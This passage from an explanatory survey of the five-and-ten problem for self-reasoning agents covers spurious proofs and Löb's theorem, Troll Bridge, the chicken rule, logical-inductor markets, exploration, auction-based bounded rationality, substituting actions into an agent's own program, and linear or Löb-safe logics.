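The agent finds no proof that action 1 pays 10, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. PA does not prove that action 1 would pay anything other than 0, so under the conjecture, 0 is the real consequence of taking it. By the same reasoning, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

Eisenstat locates the mistake in step 3, which reasons backwards from the action to the search that caused it. This is valid, but when we ask what would happen if the agent acted differently, we normally hold fixed whatever came before the action. Limiting the search to proofs of length n does not help. PA can then prove that action 1 yields 10 by simulating the agent and showing that it takes action 2, but that proof must be longer than n, while the length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with log n.

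*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposed a repaired conjecture, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that too. *Counterfactual Induction* later built proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities over time.

### Troll Bridge

In *Troll Bridge* (2019), Demski retells Eisenstat's result as a story. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay put for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll under the bridge blows it up, and the payoff is −10. For an agent that reasons in PA, the reason counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest provable payoff, as modal UDT does, and stays put by default.

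Suppose PA proves that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It must have found a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that it pays 0. PA has then proved two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross, and hence that crossing pays 10. But PA also proves that the agent would act on that last proof, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if PA proves that crossing pays −10, crossing does pay −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing pays −10. The agent does not cross, although the bridge was safe.

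Demski objects to this agent's reasoning because it is certain that the bridge would explode when it ought to be unsure. Demski does not blame it for staying put, since it acts only on proofs and cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. One commenter thought the reasoning was sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved my own consistency, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up. Some defenders of proof-based agents go further and accept that the agent's action can control whether PA is consistent.

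Demski replied with an example from chess. Suppose a player sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. It would be a mistake to reason that only bad players sacrifice their queen, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice is therefore a bad move. The player should work out what the move leads to before drawing conclusions about whoever would make it. After some discussion, Demski conceded that the proof-based agent might not be reasoning in this circular way.

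The case for calling the refusal a mistake is stronger when the agent uses probabilities. Demski's second agent assigns probability 0 to anything it can refute, and follows the chicken rule if it assigns probability 0 to an action. Otherwise it maximises its expected payoff, and stays put if the options are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10. It would then cross only because of the rule, so crossing would pay −10. The agent can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can again prove that crossing pays −10, and it refuses to cross.

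This agent is supposed to weigh risks. If the explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001, a small chance of inconsistency would be well worth taking for a gain of 10. The agent still refuses, because it is certain of the explosion no matter how unlikely it thought an inconsistency was.

Another commenter, Stuart, objected that the argument depends on what the agent does by default. Demski answered that if the agent crosses by default or in a tie, the troll can treat that as a dumb reason too. The troll can also punish epsilon-exploration, which Demski regards as a probabilistic relative of the chicken rule. Giving up the rule would allow ordinary spurious proofs again, and these are much more common than trolls. Demski thought that a full theory of logical counterfactuals might solve the problem, or that Troll Bridge might be too hard for any agent to pass.

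## Agents that learn, or are told, what each action would do

People often suggest that a little uncertainty would solve the five-and-ten problem. Even an AI system that knows its source code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will run that code correctly, so it can't be certain which bill it will take.

Demski and Garrabrant's first reply is that the spurious proof can survive the uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and in the remaining 5% it knows that each bill pays its face value. If it finds a proof that the $10 pays 0 in the 95% case, it values the $10 at 0.05 × 10 = 0.50 and the $5 at 5. The agent therefore takes the $5 if it finds the proof, which is all that the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

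Their second reply is that the source of the doubt can distort the forecast for the untaken action. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits and made it insane, and its insanity would have many other bad consequences. Avoiding the right path for this reason is a mistake, because those consequences have nothing to do with where the path leads. Making faults rarer does not help. Suppose an agent takes the $10 only after a fault, and a faulty agent loses nine out of ten bills it picks up. Its expected payoff given that it takes the $10 is $1, whether faults occur once in a thousand runs or once in a billion.

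A designer could instead make the agent slip occasionally at random, so that a slip is not a sign of damage. Slepnev objected that this goes wrong when the world contains copies of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction comes from a separate run of the agent. Suppose the agent normally takes one box and the two runs slip independently. When the run that makes the choice slips and takes both boxes, the prediction is almost certainly still "one box", so the agent receives 1,001,000. Judging by its slips, taking both boxes pays 1,000 more, yet an agent that always takes both receives only 1,000. If both runs share one random number, the agent learns the right answer from its slips, but then whoever wrote the problem has told the agent where its copies are. A critic answered that every physical agent has some independent randomness, so a theory should cope with it. Slepnev replied that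 proof-based agents do cope with it, but can't rely on it to get rid of spurious proofs.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a little uncertainty. It describes an agent that predicts its own actions as well as its observations. The agent weighs many hypotheses about its "universe", which includes both itself and its surroundings, and values an action by what it expects to observe given that it takes that action. To avoid dividing by zero, the paper assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible course of events a nonzero probability. Including one completely random universe among the hypotheses is enough to ensure this.

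A simple case shows how such an agent could still get stuck. Suppose it considers three universes, in all of which the $5 pays 5:

- With probability 90%, it always takes the $5.
- With probability 9%, it takes the $10 one time in ten and gets nothing for it.
- With probability 1%, it takes the $10 one time in ten and receives 10.

Taking the $10 would rule out the first universe and leave the second nine times as likely as the third, so the agent values the $10 at 1 and takes the $5. That choice fits the second and third universes equally well, so the odds between them stay at nine to one and the forecast for the $10 never improves, unless the agent is patient enough to try the $10 as an experiment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge to the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. But the theorem covers predictions about what actually happens,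 which the agent gets right here, and not its forecast for the $10 when it takes the $5.

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines a related agent that explains its own actions by the same rules as its observations. This agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable world. Researchers had usually assumed that the variant would fail, but nobody had proved it. The paper reports both positive and negative results. Its analysis treats the actions as if an adversary had chosen them, because useful guarantees about the agent's own actions are hard to find.

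### A market that misprices the $10

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, had already shown that an agent can keep a bad forecast forever even if it uses no proofs about its own action. The agent relies on a logical inductor, a market in which programs called traders bet on statements that nobody has yet proved. A statement's price serves as its probability, and traders who bet badly lose money and influence. Roughly, the market qualifies as a logical inductor if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

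The agent faces the five-and-ten problem every day. It looks up the market's expected payoff for each bill, given that it takes that bill, and takes the bill with the higher figure. We would hope that it learns to take the $10. But for some logical inductors it keeps taking the $5:

1. One trader starts with most of the market's wealth. It deals in conditional contracts. A contract on the $10 pays the buyer whatever the agent receives if the agent takes the $10. If the agent takes the $5, the contract is void and the buyer gets the price back.
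2. The rich trader uses its wealth to hold the price of the contract on the $5 at 5 and the price of the contract on the $10 at, say, 0.
3. A better-informed trader can buy contracts on the $10 for almost nothing, but it does not have enough money to move the price.
4. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5. The contract on the $5 pays exactly what it cost, and the contract on the $10 is void.
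5. The rich trader has lost nothing and the better-informed trader has gained nothing, so the same thing happens the next day.

One commenter under the post pointed out that modal UDT avoids this kind of failure, which suggested that the problem comes from approximating an ideal reasoner, not from the ideal itself. Another agreed that the $5 and $10 case is easy to fix. If the market's probabilities obey propositional logic and everything already proved has probability 1, the agent takes the $10. But researchers want logical inductors for problems in which the agent can't prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. The second commenter expected those problems to need new ideas.

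A third commenter asked whether a trader with most of the wealth is a fair test, and suggested funding other traders to bet that each action has at least some small probability. The reply was that these markets are hard to analyse except in the worst case. The suggested repair would also fail, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10, however likely the market considers that action.

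### Learning by exploration

Epsilon-exploration makes the agent occasionally take the $10. Each time it does, the rich trader must pay out 10 on contracts it sold for nothing, and eventually the trader can no longer hold the price down. Garrabrant found that an agent that explores pseudorandomly learns to take the $10, except on a small proportion of days when it explores.

This works only if the agent cannot foresee when it will explore. Otherwise the rich trader could offer its mispriced contracts only on days without exploration, when the contracts are sure to be void. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that knows it is not about to explore can treat the present case as different and ignore what it learned by exploring. They suggest a rule much like the chicken rule, under which an agent that is too sure of its action takes a different one.

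Exploration can be dangerous, since some actions are disastrous even once. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that explores and applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals as a random experiment, it may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not predict the theft or sees no point in punishing a one-off. The agent learns that stealing is worthwhile. If it then steals as a matter of policy, the interviewer will foresee this and won't hire it.

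In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent also earns a reward, say $100 times the probability that the market gives to its taking the $5. An agent that habitually takes the $5 receives about $105, and one that habitually takes the $10 receives about $10. But the market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the reward is the same whichever bill the agent takes while exploring, and the $10 always pays $5 more. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 and loses the reward. A predictor powerful enough to foresee the exploration would remove this difficulty, because the reward would disappear whenever the agent explored by taking the $10.

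### Testing whoever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses no payoffs for untaken actions. One reason is a problem with two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew the true value of both options and always took the better one would contradict itself, because whichever option it took, the other would pay more.

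Their agent faces a long series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates what it will receive. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a payoff. The agent must meet two conditions:

- On average, in the long run, its estimates are no higher than what it receives.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the payoffs in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

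Suppose such an agent has settled on the $5 and estimates 5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 10" predicts a higher reward every time, so the agent has to test it. Every test pays 10, so the agent never has reason to reject the hypothesis. From some point on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 10, and since it may not overestimate, it must receive at least 10 on average. So it takes the $10 in all but a vanishing fraction of cases.

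Oesterheld and colleagues escape the trap by building the agent as an auction in which each hypothesis bids the payoff it predicts. The winner chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the actual payoff. A hypothesis that predicts a payoff of zero from the $10 has no influence, because only high bids count. To stop the agent from taking the $10, a hypothesis that favors the $5 would have to bid at least $10 and collect $5, losing at least $5 each time. The rich trader in Garrabrant's market kept the agent from the $10 without losing anything. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance that adds up without limit, so even one that starts with nothing can eventually afford to bid.

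The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it does not limit how many times the agent takes the $5 early on or cover an agent that chooses only once. It also requires the recommended option to deliver the promised payoff whenever the agent takes it, including during tests. In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the closed box always contains 1,000,000 when the agent takes it alone, so the agent learns to take one box. In Garrabrant's problem with the extra reward, if the agent can look up the extra reward before it chooses, it always receives the payoff promised by the hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 10 plus the reward". The agent learns to follow this hypothesis and loses the extra reward, as the exploring agent does.

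Random exploration would also fix the problem for an agent that uses a logical inductor, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require an agent to randomise, or to minimise regret, which is how much more the best option would have paid. In one of their examples, the first option pays 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent takes it, and the second always pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes the second option has no regret but receives only 1/4, while one that always takes the first receives 3/4 despite a regret of 1/4.

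### Putting the action in by hand

An outsider can find out what taking the $10 would pay by replacing the agent with a program that returns 10. A proposal on LessWrong gives the agent the same ability by making the universe program take an agent program as its input. To evaluate the $10, the agent constructs a copy of itself that returns 10 in this situation and otherwise behaves as before, then looks for a proof of what the universe program pays that copy.

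This blocks the argument from Löb's theorem. The original spurious statement became true when the agent took the $5. The new statement, "the universe pays 0 to the copy that returns 10", is false whatever the agent does, so a sound system never proves it. The proposal illustrates this with a professor who wonders whether to slash his own tires. If he reasons that he would only do it for a good reason, such as needing an excuse to miss an appointment, slashing them seems like a good idea. He should instead imagine doing it now, with no such reason.

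A commenter agreed that this solves the five-and-ten problem, but objected that it is basically causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it would cause if someone set the action from outside and left everything else alone. Updateless decision theory was meant for problems where that approach fails, such as those where a simulation of the agent also makes the choice. In Newcomb's problem, if we insert the modified copy only where the agent chooses, the prediction stays the same and taking both boxes looks better by 1,000. If we also insert it in the prediction, taking one box looks better, but someone must first identify every part of the universe that counts as the agent.

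The proposal's author accepted that the agent would sometimes fail to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other's code. Suppose the opponent cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. To evaluate cooperation, the agent considers a copy of itself that always cooperates, and the opponent defects against that copy. The agent concludes that the opponent will defect either way, so it defects too. The author aimed only to make very simple decisions possible for an agent that reasons about itself.

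Standard decision theory also supplies the consequences of untaken actions from outside. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* describes Leonard Savage's framework, in which an act is defined as a function from states of the world to consequences. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) uses structural equations, which specify how each variable depends on others and therefore what would happen if one were changed. Under the proposed "personal decision theory", an agent should choose the action that does best according to its own subjective model of what each action would bring it. An agent with such a model has no trouble choosing between the two bills, but it needs a source for the model.

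Some philosophers would not count a resemblance to causal decision theory as a fault. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends that theory by arguing that a theory of choice should work for actual problems "that involve no fantastic elements". This standard is reasonable for people, who rarely meet perfect predictors, but less reassuring for programs, since anyone can copy a program exactly.

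### Changing the logic

In a forum post, Taylor tried linear logic, which treats premises as resources. For example, a rule that turns a dollar into a candy bar uses up the dollar. In Taylor's model, the agent begins with one "start" token. One rule turns the token into $5 and another turns it into $10, so the agent can use only one of them. The agent looks for the proof that ends with the most money and takes the $10.

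Taylor then adds the fact that the agent runs some program M. Once the agent has taken the $10, a further rule lets it conclude that M returns "ten". It can't use this rule before it acts, so it can't work out its choice from its source code. If it learned beforehand that M returns "five", taking the $10 would produce a contradiction, from which it could derive any payoff, even $1,000,000. An agent that seeks the highest guaranteed payoff would then take the $10, so nobody could have correctly told it that M returns "five". Taylor acknowledged that this is essentially Benson-Tilsen's solution of looking for the best payoff first. When a commenter asked what linear logic added, Taylor answered that the model needs no infinite search for proofs, handles multi-step decisions more elegantly and works for agents that don't know their own source code.

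Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, blocks Löb's theorem itself by giving up positive introspection for both knowledge and belief. Positive introspection for belief means that whenever the agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. Löb's theorem can be derived from this assumption if the agent can also form beliefs about self-referential sentences, believes every theorem of its logic and believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Without positive introspection, the agent's knowledge is still always true and its beliefs are still consistent, but when it knows something, it does not always know that it knows it.

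Ahrenbach's logics describe knowledge and belief but contain no actions or payoffs, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents based on them would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The logics also do not carry over easily to a proof-based agent that uses PA, because PA can check any given proof and so can prove that any provable statement is provable. Blocking Löb's theorem removes only one way for an agent to become certain that it will take the $5. If it became certain in some other way, it could still use the material conditional to derive any payoff for the $10.

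### Is the problem only an artefact?

In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, a response to Taylor's post, a critic argued that the five-and-ten problem arises only because researchers replace the counterfactual "if" with the logical "if" so that they can reuse existing proof systems. The critic thought almost any other design would avoid the problem, so a design deserves little credit for doing so. Taylor replied that other theories have trouble too. Conditional probabilities lead to the 0/0 problem, and causal decision theory can value the $10 only by imagining something physically impossible. Suppose a demon would destroy the universe if anything violated the laws of physics. Since nothing does, the demon should make no difference, but it changes how causal decision theory values every action the agent does not take. The critic conceded that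 the problem was broader than it had seemed, but still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

Garrabrant's market supports Taylor's view, because the agent takes the $5 day after day even though the rich trader never uses a material conditional to value the $10. But the critic is right that getting the $10 is a weak test. Agents that test optimistic hypotheses and agents that substitute actions into their own programs pass it, although both kinds can go wrong when something in the world predicts them.

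Demski and Garrabrant consider a stronger version of the critic's view, in which no counterfactuals are correct and agents invent them. They think this leaves the main question unanswered, because intelligent agents do something in the real world when they make decisions, and people have no trouble taking the $10.
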